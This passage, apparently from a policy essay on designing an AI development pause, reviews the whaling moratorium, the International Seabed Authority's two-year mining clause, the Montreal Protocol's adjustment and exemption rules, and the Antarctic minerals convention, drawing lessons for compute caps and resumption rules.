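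Japan then used the procedure that the Commission had never applied. In *Catch limits for western North Pacific sei, Bryde's and common minke whales*, Japan's RMP Team calculated annual limits of 174 sei whales, 187 Bryde's whales and 180 minke whales, each less than 1 per cent of the estimated population. The Fisheries Agency of Japan later published a limit of 205 fin whales, about 1 per cent of the estimated population.

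Like Norway, Japan chose the 60 per cent setting instead of the Commission's 72 per cent. In 2024 the Commission passed a European resolution, by 37 votes to 12, criticising the whaling countries for using limits "less conservative" than those it had accepted, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*. The difference may be temporary. When Aldrin and colleagues extended the standard trial to 300 years, the stock ended at 73 per cent of its original size under the looser setting and 76 per cent under the stricter one. The difference matters more over the first century, which covers the lifetimes of people now alive.

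The Commission met most recently in Hobart, Australia, from 27 September to 2 October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda, with Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo, proposed a task force to re-examine the procedures for calculating commercial quotas. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) reports that the resolution was withdrawn on the last day, so the moratorium remains intact. A proposal for a South Atlantic sanctuary also failed again.

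### A broken promise or a change of purpose

Supporters of whaling see this history as a broken promise. Governments signed the 1946 convention to conserve whales and so make possible "the orderly development of the whaling industry". They adopted a pause that seemed to depend on scientific uncertainty, and their own scientists then resolved enough of that uncertainty to recommend a method unanimously. Opponents of whaling responded with new conditions, and some opponents would have kept the ban even if whaling countries had met every condition.

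Opponents reply that the Commission legitimately changed its purpose. Its members had promised only to consider other limits, and they did so for decades. In a draft circulated by the International Whaling Commission (2018), the sponsors of the Florianópolis Declaration pointed to changes in research methods and international law since 1946. Parsons (2026) writes in *The evolution of the International Whaling Commission* that commissioners now give conservation at least as much priority as catch quotas.

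OceanCare's *IWC70* claims too much when it treats the recovery of some whale populations as proof that the moratorium succeeded. The International Whaling Commission put the number of humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere at about 97,000 in 2015, or 70 per cent of the level before whaling, but it had banned hunting them about two decades before the moratorium. The unused Revised Management Procedure would also have set a catch limit of zero for any stock below 54 per cent of its original size, so it would have required the same thing as the moratorium for the most depleted stocks. The moratorium added protection mainly for more plentiful whales, such as minkes, and against the kind of cheating that the Soviet Union had practised under catch limits.

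Opponents of whaling have the better case on the wording of paragraph 10(e), which requires the commission only to consider new catch limits, and resumption has never had the three-quarters majority it needs. But a government deciding whether to join a similar pause would probably care more about what happened to those who trusted this one. Japan gave up its objection, spent three decades asking the other members to lift the ban, and then left the commission. Norway kept its objection and has hunted commercially since 1993 while remaining a member in good standing.

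Paragraph 10(e) could have reversed the default, so that any limits the Scientific Committee recommended unanimously would take effect unless three-quarters of the members rejected them. Minke whaling might well have resumed in the 1990s under that rule. But governments that opposed whaling on principle would have had much less reason to vote for the moratorium, and it would have failed in 1982 if two of its supporters had voted against it instead.

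## Seabed mining: a deadline that passed without rules

The International Whaling Commission had to review its moratorium by 1990, but nothing changed when the date passed. The treaties on seabed mining contain a deadline with a penalty. If a government asks for mining rules, the responsible council has two years to adopt them. If it fails, it may have to approve mines without them. Nauru, a small Pacific island state, made that request in 2021. The council missed the July 2023 deadline, and by late 2026 it had neither adopted rules nor approved a mine.

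### An industry that had to wait

Mining companies are mainly interested in polymetallic nodules, lumps that lie on the deep seabed and contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Many nodules are in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Supporters of mining want the metals for the energy transition, while opponents fear permanent damage to ecosystems that scientists barely know.

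The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, concluded in 1982 and in force since 1994, makes the seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of humankind, so no state may claim any of it. Anyone who wants to mine there needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority, which the Convention created. Industrial countries disliked parts of this scheme, and a second treaty, the *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, changed the Authority's finances and voting rules. The Authority now has more than 170 members, but the United States never joined the Convention.

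Neither treaty contains detailed mining rules. The 1994 Agreement requires the Authority to adopt them as seabed activity progresses, and refers to "the prolonged delay in commercial deep seabed mining". Waiting made sense because nobody was ready to mine and the Authority could learn from exploration. It adopted rules for exploring nodules in 2000 and for two other kinds of deposit in 2010 and 2012. By July 2023 it had issued 31 exploration licences but had not allowed anyone to mine, according to Mining Weekly's *Deep-sea mining authority targets 2025 for regulations*.

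The effect was much like a moratorium, although no treaty called it one. It was easier to accept than an AI pause would be, because seabed companies had to postpone a business that did not yet exist, while AI companies would have to stop work that already earns them money.

### How the two-year clause works

Section 1, paragraph 15 of the annex to the 1994 Agreement sets out what happens if the Authority takes too long to adopt rules.

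1. A government whose company intends to apply for permission to mine asks the Authority's Council to adopt the rules.
2. The Council must complete the rules within two years of the request.
3. If it has not done so and an application is pending, the Council "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the application. It must base its decision on the two treaties, any rules it has adopted provisionally, and the principle of treating contractors equally.

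The clause therefore changes what happens when there are no rules. Before anyone uses it, no mining takes place. Once two years have passed and a company has applied, the Council can no longer put the application aside just because the rules are unfinished.

### Who can block the rules, and who can block a mine

The Council has 36 members. Four are major consumers or importers of the metals, four are among the countries that have invested most in seabed mining, and four are major exporters. Another six are developing countries with special interests, such as island and landlocked states, and the Authority elects the remaining 18 to balance the regions. Each group of four votes as a chamber, and the developing countries among the other 24 members form a fourth.

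Under the Convention, the Council can adopt mining rules only by consensus, meaning that no member formally objects. The 1994 Agreement keeps this requirement. The Assembly, which includes every member of the Authority, must then approve the rules.

Applications to mine, by contrast, go first to the Legal and Technical Commission. The Council elects its 41 experts, who decide by simple majority. If the Commission recommends approval, the Council can refuse only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in every chamber. If the Council does nothing, the application normally counts as approved after 60 days. Without a favourable recommendation, the Council can still approve the application, but only by a two-thirds vote.

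| Council decision | What it takes if all 36 members vote | Smallest group that can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt mining rules | No formal objection | Any 1 member |
| Reject a mine that the Commission recommends | 24 votes, with a majority in every chamber | 2 members of a chamber of four |
| Approve a mine that the Commission does not recommend | 24 votes, with no chamber opposed by majority | 3 members of a chamber of four |

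Two of the four investor countries could therefore prevent a mine from being rejected, even if the other 34 members wanted to reject it. But countries that invested in exploration can change their minds. France and Germany, which will both sit in the investors' group from 2027, have called for a halt to seabed mining.

This arrangement is close to one that contract theory suggests for avoiding deadlock, in which a technical body's proposal takes effect unless its superiors agree to reject it. The drawback is that a company would gain a great deal from influence over the Commission, because with everyone voting, 21 experts could make a recommendation that 23 of the 36 governments could not overturn.

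The two voting rules also give a government that wants mining under light regulation a reason to object to strict rules and wait for the clause to take effect. A government that opposes all mining could object too, but it would risk allowing mining if the clause means what it appears to mean.

### Nauru starts the clock

Nauru sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. In June 2021, Nauru told the Authority that NORI intended to apply for a mining contract. The request took effect on 9 July 2021, so the Council had until 9 July 2023.

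Because of the pandemic, the Council did not meet until December 2021, five months into the two-year period (Tsioumanis and Ovalle, 2023, *Summary of the Twenty-eighth Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority*). It then met three times in 2022 and again in March 2023. The deadline expired the day before its July session opened.

By then, governments were arguing about what the clause required. Read literally, "shall" applies to both verbs, so the Council would have to consider an application and approve it. In a decision that the International Seabed Authority (2023) published on 31 March, the Council adopted a weaker reading, under which it had to consider an application but could decide whether to approve it. The Commission was also free to make no recommendation. If it made none, the voting rules would require NORI's supporters to find 24 votes, instead of requiring its opponents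 to do so.

RIFS (2023), a sustainability research institute in Potsdam, went further in a submission to the Authority. It argued that a company with an approved plan still may not mine without a contract, and that the Authority has always based its contracts on regulations it had already adopted. The Council could also attach any conditions to a provisional approval.

The text gives the Council's reading some support, because "consider" adds little if approval is automatic. But that reading leaves "shall" with hardly any force. The RIFS argument is harder to accept, at least in its strongest form. On that view, a company could win provisional approval and still have to wait for the missing rules, so the drafters would have written a remedy for missing rules that worked only once the rules existed.

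The International Seabed Authority's Council left several other questions open in March. Members disagreed about whether the Council could postpone an application, whether the Commission had to review one, and what would happen between a provisional approval and a contract. On 21 July, twelve days after the deadline, the Council adopted another decision, in which it acknowledged that it had not finished the rules and repeated that commercial mining "should not be carried out" without them. If a company applied anyway, the Council would reconsider what the clause meant at its next meeting, before the Commission had finished reviewing the application.

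In effect, the Council responded to the missed deadline by planning to discuss the consequences if that became necessary. IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, reported that the Council also "intends" to adopt the rules in 2025, but nothing would happen if it missed this new target.

NORI did not apply for approval when the deadline passed. The Metals Company's chief executive, Gerard Barron, said that the firm would not apply before July 2024, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Metals Company will not submit deep-sea mining application before next July* (2023). Without a pending application, the third step of the clause could not take effect. Barron's caution is understandable, because investors would have had to finance a mine on the basis of a provisional approval that many governments considered worthless.

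### Three more years of drafting

The Council also missed its second target. In July 2025 it finished a line-by-line reading of all 107 draft regulations (Bottollier-Depois, *New deep sea mining rules lack consensus despite US pressure*, 2025). But much of the text was still in square brackets, which mark wording that negotiators have not agreed on (IISD, *ISA Council to Engage in Intersessional Work on Deep-Sea Mining Code*). That month, Surangel Whipps, the president of Palau, told the Assembly that it should not follow "artificial deadlines" (quoted in allAfrica, *Governments Leave ISA Negotiations Without Promised Ocean Action*, 2025).

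The most recent session, in July 2026, ended without a date for adopting the rules. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), the Council asked the secretariat to draft a roadmap with milestones, which members will discuss in March 2027. Malawi wanted the roadmap to depend on finishing the substance of the rules, with no fixed date. Japan complained of prolonged delay, and Uganda said that the rules were supposed to allow mining, not defer it indefinitely. Nauru said that a process "that outlasts its own purpose delivers nothing to no one", and reminded the meeting that it had used the clause five years earlier.

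By then, 46 countries had called for a moratorium or a precautionary pause until scientists know more about the deep sea. That is far short of a majority, and a formal moratorium would require broad agreement. But any one of these countries with a seat on the Council can prolong the existing halt by objecting to the rules.

Unresolved questions, as well as obstruction, have delayed the rules. Delegates still have to decide who pays for environmental damage, how to share the profits among all countries, and how to compensate states whose mines on land would lose business. Some want companies to pay for the environmental costs of mining, but nobody knows how to calculate them. In the whaling case, governments declined to use a rule that scientists had finished. For seabed mining, much of the science is missing, and governments have not agreed how much of it they need. Vanuatu raised that question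 at the 2026 Assembly by distinguishing the "best available science" from "sufficient scientific evidence". The best available evidence about a little-known ecosystem might still be very poor. The Assembly discussed the point for a week without reaching consensus.

Negotiators of an AI pause would face the same question, and the seabed talks suggest that exploration may not answer it. In July 2026 the chair of the Commission, Sissel Eriksen, reported that many contractors were spending much less on exploration than planned, which they blamed on the lack of mining rules. Yet their surveys are one of the main sources of the environmental data that the Authority needs to write those rules, and the Council is reluctant to adopt rules without that research. Safety research during a pause could suffer from the same problem if companies had to fund it without knowing what results would allow them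 to resume.

### The contractors and the secretariat

The Authority's secretariat has no vote, but it prepares the negotiating texts, and the secretary-general signs the contracts. Michael Lodge, a British lawyer, held that post when Nauru made its request. Critics accused the secretariat under him of being too close to the contractors, which he denied. In 2024 the members elected Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian, to succeed him, and she took over on 1 January 2025.

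The outcome does not look like simple capture by mining companies, because under Lodge the Authority adopted no mining rules and approved no mine. This is weak evidence, however, since a secretariat that favoured the contractors might have influenced the wording of the draft rules without being able to get them adopted. The consensus rule protects the Authority from a captured secretariat, but it also makes it just as hard for an honest one to get anything done.

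Accusations of company influence continued after Lodge left. In the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), a scientist at a campaign group accused mining companies of "putting inappropriate pressure" on the Authority. That month, the Assembly considered whether to let contractors attend its meetings as observers, as campaign groups do. Jamaica, Tonga and Nauru supported this, citing contractors' contributions to the Authority's work. The African Group considered the contractors' operational knowledge useful and did not object, but noted their direct commercial interests. The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups, warned of "corporate capture".

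The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that, under the compromise, four contractors, including NORI, may attend the Assembly's public meetings in 2027 and speak if the president invites them, but they do not become observers. Contractors probably have more important ways to influence decisions than attending public meetings. At the same session, the Council settled several decisions in long closed meetings and adopted them in its final hour without public debate. Observers, including those worried about company influence, could not see who had asked for what.

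### The way round the Authority

The Metals Company found a way to seek permission without the Council. In March 2025, just before the last day of a Council session, its American subsidiary announced that it would apply to mine under United States law. The Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 lets American companies seek a licence to explore the seabed in international waters and then a commercial recovery permit to mine it. The law had been largely dormant since Congress passed it.

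President Trump signed an executive order on 24 April 2025 to speed up such permits, aiming to secure supplies of important minerals and reduce American dependence on rivals. Carvalho had already responded to the company's announcement by warning that any unilateral mining would violate international law. The United States holds that it is applying its own law. It is not a party to the Convention, so it has no seat on the Council and no duty to wait for the Council's rules.

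The American process has moved faster than the Authority's. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which handles the applications, published a combined application for a licence and a permit in August 2026, according to The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026). On 30 September two conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying an exploration application from the company, the first such certification under Trump. They argue that NOAA withheld documents the public had a right to see, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

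On 9 November The Metals Company said it expected NOAA to decide on the licence and the permit by mid-December. Its shares rose 13 per cent that morning (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Later that month, the US government awarded its first exploration leases for deep-sea minerals, but these cover American waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction. A private company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026).

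The Authority has struggled to respond. The American applications overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority had reserved for its own future mining arm, partly for the benefit of developing countries. In January 2026, at the Council's request, Carvalho wrote to 21 contractors asking whether anything might put them in breach of their obligations. All of them said no, and two called the inquiry unlawful. NORI and its sister company in Tonga then took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. These were the first contentious cases the Chamber had received, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). On 18 July the Chamber ordered the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions, and told both sides not to make the dispute worse.

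Two days later, the Council extended NORI's exploration contract. Several governments insisted that the extension did not prejudge the inquiry. Greenpeace opposed the extension, arguing that the company's plan depends on holding claims under both the Authority and American law. The company's subsidiaries hold contracts with the Authority that keep competitors away from the area, and the American application uses data they collected under those contracts.

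The Council may have had little choice. Under the 1994 Agreement, it must extend an exploration contract if the contractor has tried in good faith to meet the contract's terms but could not prepare to mine for reasons beyond the contractor's control. The lack of mining rules is arguably such a reason. The Council's delay may therefore have helped NORI keep its claim while its parent company sought permission elsewhere.

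Slow negotiations probably made the American route more attractive, but they may not have caused the American decision. An administration that wanted its own supply of minerals might have issued the same order even if the Authority had adopted strict rules in 2023. Finished rules would still have given companies a lawful alternative and other governments a clearer standard for judging American permits.

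An AI pause that left out a country able to build advanced AI would be vulnerable to the same problem. Members might spend years refining the resumption rule while companies moved their work to that country. A pause that included both the United States and China would be much less vulnerable, although either could still withdraw.

### What the deadline changed

Nauru's request did make the subject urgent. The Council met more often, although it was also catching up after the pandemic, and in 2024 it began to work from a single text containing all the draft regulations. Nauru had hoped to bring mining closer, but its request may also have strengthened the opposition. The request alarmed governments and campaigners who had paid little attention to the seabed, and more countries began calling for a pause.

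The deadline could not produce agreement because the Council still needed consensus, so any member could block the rules. The threat meant to make members compromise also weakened once the Council, which had itself missed the deadline, interpreted the consequences of missing it. Either the Council or the Assembly could have asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber for an advisory opinion on the clause, but the Council chose to keep discussing it informally.

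The clause still carried a risk. If NORI had applied in July 2023 and the Commission had recommended approval, two governments in one small chamber of the Council might have been enough to get the mine approved. The Council avoided that situation because one company decided to wait.

Missing the deadline also had some benefits. In March 2025 delegates agreed that the rules should prevent "harmful effects" on the marine environment, not only "serious harm". If the Council had rushed the rules through in 2023, they might have contained the weaker standard, and one objection would then have been enough to block a correction.

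Finke's five-year timetable for an AI pause would need a clearer default than the seabed clause. If the drafters want the threat of lapse to make governments compromise, they should state exactly what lapses and let an independent court settle disputes. But a more credible threat would also be more dangerous. The seabed clause could at worst have allowed a mine in one part of the Pacific under poor rules, whereas a similar clause in an AI treaty could remove the limits on every developer at once. A smaller penalty, such as a single modest increase in the compute cap if the later body missed its deadline, would be safer. Governments that wanted to resume would then gain something from a deadlock, and those that feared resumption would have a reason to negotiate without the risk of losing every limit at the deadline.

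## Ozone: a treaty that left its limits to later decisions and tightened them

The seabed rules stalled partly because any government on the Council could block them. Governments protecting the ozone layer also left most of their limits to later meetings, but a large majority could change those limits for everyone. In 1987 they agreed to halve consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the late 1990s. By the end of 1992 they had agreed that richer countries would stop consuming them almost entirely by 1996.

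The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer and damage crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, were damaging this layer.

### A convention without limits

Governments adopted the first ozone treaty, the *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, on 22 March 1985. Its parties must study the ozone layer, share data and cooperate on alternative technologies. "Should it be found" that an activity damages the layer, they must also adopt appropriate measures against it. The Convention sets no limit on any chemical, but Article 8 lets the parties adopt protocols, which are further treaties that bind only the states that join them.

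Negotiators had already tried and failed to finish a protocol on CFCs. A resolution in the UN Environment Programme's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1985) asked the agency to continue the talks and hold a conference, "if possible in 1987", to adopt a protocol. The resolution set no consequence for missing that date. But in May 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987.

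A government that signed the Convention committed to very little. If it disliked the limits set later, it could stay out of the protocol, and its companies would have lost nothing in the meantime.

### The first limits and their default

HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the British government's printed text, gives the limits as first written. From mid-1989, a country's CFC consumption, meaning production plus imports minus exports, could not exceed its 1986 level. It had to fall to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. Production had similar limits. For halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, the Protocol required only a freeze from 1992. Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay each step by ten years.

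Unusually, the cut to 50 per cent would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of the parties' total CFC consumption, decided otherwise. An earlier UNEP draft had set the second threshold at half of global consumption, so the final text made the cut harder to cancel. Governments that opposed the cut could not stop it by stalling. The parties never cancelled it, and in 1990 they agreed by consensus on deeper cuts instead.

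### How the parties change a limit

Under the Protocol, a change to the limits goes through these steps.

1. Expert panels review the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its costs. The parties choose the panels and must assess the limits at least every four years.
2. The secretariat circulates a proposed change at least six months before the parties meet.
3. The parties try to reach consensus, and vote only if they fail.
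4. If the change affects only the amount or timing of cuts to a chemical that the Protocol already covers, it is an *adjustment*. It binds every party, including any that voted against it, and usually takes effect six months after official notice.
5. If it adds a new chemical or changes the voting rules, it is an *amendment*. It also needs two-thirds if it goes to a vote, but it binds only the parties that ratify it. Each amendment can set the number of ratifications it needs to take effect, and the main ones have set it at 20.

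Under the original text, an adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. A few large consumers could therefore block an adjustment. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) kept the two-thirds requirement but replaced the consumption test with separate majorities among the developing countries entitled to the ten-year delay and among all the other parties.

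Suppose that 140 developing countries and 50 others vote. An adjustment needs 127 votes, including at least 71 from the first group and 26 from the second. Twenty-five countries in the second group could block it, but no single country could, however much of the controlled chemicals it consumed. In practice the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, although the possibility of a vote may have discouraged governments from holding out.

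The main changes for the richer countries were as follows.

| Meeting | Effect |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 (original text) | CFCs fall to 50 per cent from 1998; halons freeze from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | CFCs and halons end by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Halons end by 1994 and CFCs by 1996 |
| Vienna, 1995 | Methyl bromide, a pesticide, ends by 2010 |
| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide ends by 2005 |

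Adjustments took effect fairly quickly. The parties adopted the London adjustments on 29 June 1990, and they entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The Copenhagen adjustments took about ten months. The parties also made small corrections, such as lowering one part of the allowance for HCFCs, a less damaging substitute for CFCs, from 3.1 to 2.8 per cent of a country's 1989 CFC consumption in 1995, according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*.

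Amendments are slower and may never bind everyone. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 limits HFCs, another group of substitutes, which do not destroy ozone but strongly warm the climate. By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, so the amendment appears to be working even though 22 parties have not ratified it.

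The Kigali Amendment extended an ozone treaty to climate change, but a country that objects to this wider purpose can decline to ratify the amendment. Members of the whaling commission also came to pursue a different purpose, but whaling countries could escape the results only by keeping an objection or leaving. The drafters of an AI pause could follow the Protocol by letting a vote change the compute cap for everyone but not extend the treaty to, say, the use of existing models.

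### Exemptions for uses without a substitute

The Protocol's closest equivalent to a resumption rule is its system of exemptions, which let a country produce or import a chemical after the general deadline. People may also keep using old stocks. Aircraft still carry halon 1301 to put out fires, more than 30 years after richer countries stopped making it for general use. In UNEP's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025), the parties expressed concern that long-term supply is uncertain.

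UNEP's *Decision IV/25* defines an *essential use* as one that is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and has no feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, a country may produce or import more of the chemical only if users have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the use and its emissions, and if stocks are insufficient. A government nominates the use, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel makes a recommendation, and the parties decide. They have allowed CFCs for asthma inhalers on this basis.

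None of these criteria requires anyone to show that the chemical has become safe. The parties accept some further damage because people need the product and the quantity is small. This test would be less suitable for an AI pause, because a single training run could produce a dangerous system even if patients badly needed the large medical model being trained and no smaller one could replace it. A party seeking an exemption would have to provide evidence of safety as well as need.

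Exemptions for methyl bromide, which growers use to kill soil pests, have a looser economic test. A *critical use* must have no feasible alternative, and losing the chemical must cause "a significant market disruption", according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Methyl Bromide*. Growers apply to their government, which may then nominate the use for an exemption. In the United States, each round of this process took up to three years, according to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*.

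The amounts fell steeply, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). The figures below are in tonnes and include developing countries from 2015, when their own deadline arrived.

| Year of use | Requested | Approved | Approved for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 9,553 |
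| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 5,356 |
| 2012 | 1,460 | 1,261 | 994 |
| 2015 | 917 | 745 | 377 |
| 2020 | 111 | 89 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 0 |

The last 2.85 tonnes were for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where the provincial government allows no other chemical fumigant because of groundwater concerns. In UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/8*, the parties note that Canada has committed to making no request for 2026.

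These figures somewhat overstate the fall in actual use. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel warns that some growers may have used old stocks instead of changing their methods, and estimates that unreported stocks may be about 1,000 tonnes. The phase-out also excludes methyl bromide used for quarantine treatment of traded goods.

### The dispute over American stocks

The United States received about 60 per cent of the methyl bromide exemptions for 2005. American companies held 12,994 tonnes of the chemical in 2004, more than the country's exemption for the following year. The parties had agreed to allow new production only if existing stocks were insufficient, yet the United States acquired 7,613 tonnes for critical uses in 2005. *Other Regulatory Information*, a page on the American programme, described the inventory as a "safety net" for the move to alternatives.

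The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel partly defends this practice on the grounds that private owners might not make their stocks available to growers with an exemption, and that some stocks might be meant for quarantine or for customers abroad. But if owners can always hold stocks back, the condition does little to limit new production.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the American rules for 2005 in court, arguing that the government should have made growers use more of the stocks first. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled against the group, holding that decisions the parties make after ratification are not law that American courts can enforce. If a body created later under an AI pause decided who could exceed the compute cap, an American court might likewise not enforce the decision unless Congress had given it legal force.

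Companies may also influence the technical advice. The disclaimer in the panel's 2024 evaluation mentions the companies and organisations that employ its members. Experts from industry know which alternatives work in practice, but their employers may sell the chemical or its replacement. Members disclose their interests, and in 2012 the parties adopted guidelines on conflicts of interest. A member's judgement can also be affected by a career spent replacing a chemical. In 2026, one member of the methyl bromide committee told UNEP that they had worked for more than 30 years on projects to eliminate the chemical.

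American growers probably got more methyl bromide than a strict reading of the criteria would have allowed. But their government had to justify each new request, and the ban applied unless the parties approved an exemption. American exemptions fell to zero for 2017. If exemptions had continued until the parties voted to end them, growers could have kept them just by preventing a decision.

### Why governments kept agreeing to cuts

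Affordable substitutes made deeper cuts easier to accept. A few chemical companies made most CFCs, and they could profit by selling the replacements. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Governments also had relatively few factories to regulate.

Trade restrictions made it costly to stay out of the Protocol. The original text required parties to ban imports of the chemicals it limited from non-parties within a year, and to work towards a ban on products that contained them. The London Amendment extended the bans and applied them to parties that had not accepted the limits on a particular chemical. A government could refuse to ratify an amendment, but it might then lose trade in the chemicals the amendment covered. Countries that had not joined were exempt if they could prove that they complied with the limits.

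Developing countries also received money from the Multilateral Fund, which the London Amendment created to pay the extra costs of replacing the chemicals. If the money was inadequate, a developing country could notify the secretariat that it could not meet its limits, and the parties had to consider the matter before they could begin non-compliance proceedings against it. This gave richer countries a reason to keep paying. By their 2015 deadline, developing countries had replaced 91.5 per cent of the methyl bromide uses covered by the phase-out, largely through projects that the Fund and individual governments financed.

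The Fund must persuade donors to contribute every three years. For 2024–2026 they agreed on just under $1 billion, the largest amount so far, according to IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. The panel estimated that the Fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for the next three years, allAfrica reported in November 2026. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that the parties then approved $695 million. If that figure is right, donors have agreed to little more than half of the lower estimate.

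The treaty's results are also unusually easy to measure. By the end of October 2025, 194 of the 198 parties had reported their data for the previous year. Scientists can check such reports against measurements of the atmosphere, a method that cannot detect a secret AI training run. They have found that emissions of one gas, HFC-23, do not match what governments report, and the parties have asked for an explanation.

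These conditions were all present at once, so one treaty is not enough to tell which of them were necessary. An AI pause could copy the trade restrictions and the fund, and chipmaking is also concentrated in a few companies. Substitutes would be harder to find. A refrigerator works just as well with a different gas, but a government that wants more capable AI may find no alternative.

### Whether the precedent fits an AI pause

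The Vienna Convention is a weaker precedent for an AI pause than it may seem. Governments could join in 1985 without stopping anything, so they had little to lose if later talks failed. Finke would impose the restrictions first, so governments would make their main sacrifice before the later talks, and others could use those talks to demand concessions from them.

Ozone scientists had to show that chemicals were causing harm, and their growing evidence supported further cuts. The later body for an AI pause would instead need evidence that more capable systems would not cause harm.

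A mistake could also be harder to reverse under an AI pause. The ozone parties could grant an exemption the following year if they banned a chemical too early. If the members of an AI pause raised the cap too early, they could lower it again, but they might not be able to recall a model that people had already copied.

The difference in direction also changes what happens to a country that loses a vote. A country outvoted on an ozone adjustment would have to close factories or find substitutes, while one outvoted on raising the compute cap could keep the old cap for its own companies. Relaxing a limit by majority vote therefore looks less intrusive than tightening one. But the country's own restraint would not protect it from a rival's more capable AI, so a cautious great power would probably still insist on a veto.

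The Protocol is a better model for keeping a pause effective than for ending it. A compute cap must fall as training methods improve, and they improve much too fast for reviews every four years to keep up. The MIRI draft lets one government veto a lower cap. Drafters could instead copy the default for the 50 per cent CFC cut and schedule reductions that take effect unless a large majority cancels them.

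This would keep a deadlock from gradually loosening the pause, but it would make inspection harder. A cap that started at 10²⁴ FLOP and fell by a factor of three each year, to match the estimated progress in training methods, would be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years. Sixteen H100 chips could do that much computation in about three days, so inspectors would have to monitor much smaller groups of chips than the MIRI draft requires.

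## Antarctic minerals and Arctic fish: bans that last until a future regime exists

The ozone parties restricted chemicals that companies were already selling. In treaties covering Antarctica and the central Arctic Ocean, governments banned industries that did not yet exist, and those industries cannot start until there are rules that nobody has written yet. Finke's survey of precedents omits these treaties, although their legal form is the closest to a pause that begins before its resumption rule exists. A third treaty, on fishing in the Bering Sea, includes a numerical resumption rule.

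### A finished rulebook that nobody ratified

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and most others recognise none of the claims. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 set that dispute aside and reserved the continent for peaceful purposes, but it did not mention mining. A mine would have reopened the dispute, because somebody would have had to license it and collect royalties. In 1977 the treaty's Consultative Parties, the states that take decisions under it, urged everyone to refrain from mining while they worked on rules.

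After six years of formal negotiation, governments concluded the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* in Wellington on 2 June 1988. Under its preamble, the regime had to be acceptable both to states that claim territory and to states that reject the claims. The convention would have created a commission to decide, by consensus, whether to open an area to mining companies. A smaller committee for each open area would have set the terms and issued permits, with advice from scientists. Governments left these decisions to later bodies but set a standard for them to apply, under which nobody could have mined until there was enough information to judge that the activity would not do significant damage.

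The minerals convention could enter into force only if every country with a territorial claim joined. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, and voters saw what an oil spill does to a cold coast. Australia, with support from France, then decided against joining and pushed for a treaty to protect the whole Antarctic environment, according to Tracey in *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*. No state ever ratified the convention, according to *The Antarctic Treaty System*.

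Two governments undid six years of work in about a year. Negotiators who insisted on writing a resumption rule before an AI pause began would run the same risk, and no pause would be in force while they waited for ratification. In Antarctica, the informal restraint of 1977 applied in the meantime, but hardly anyone was trying to mine there.

### What must happen before anyone can mine

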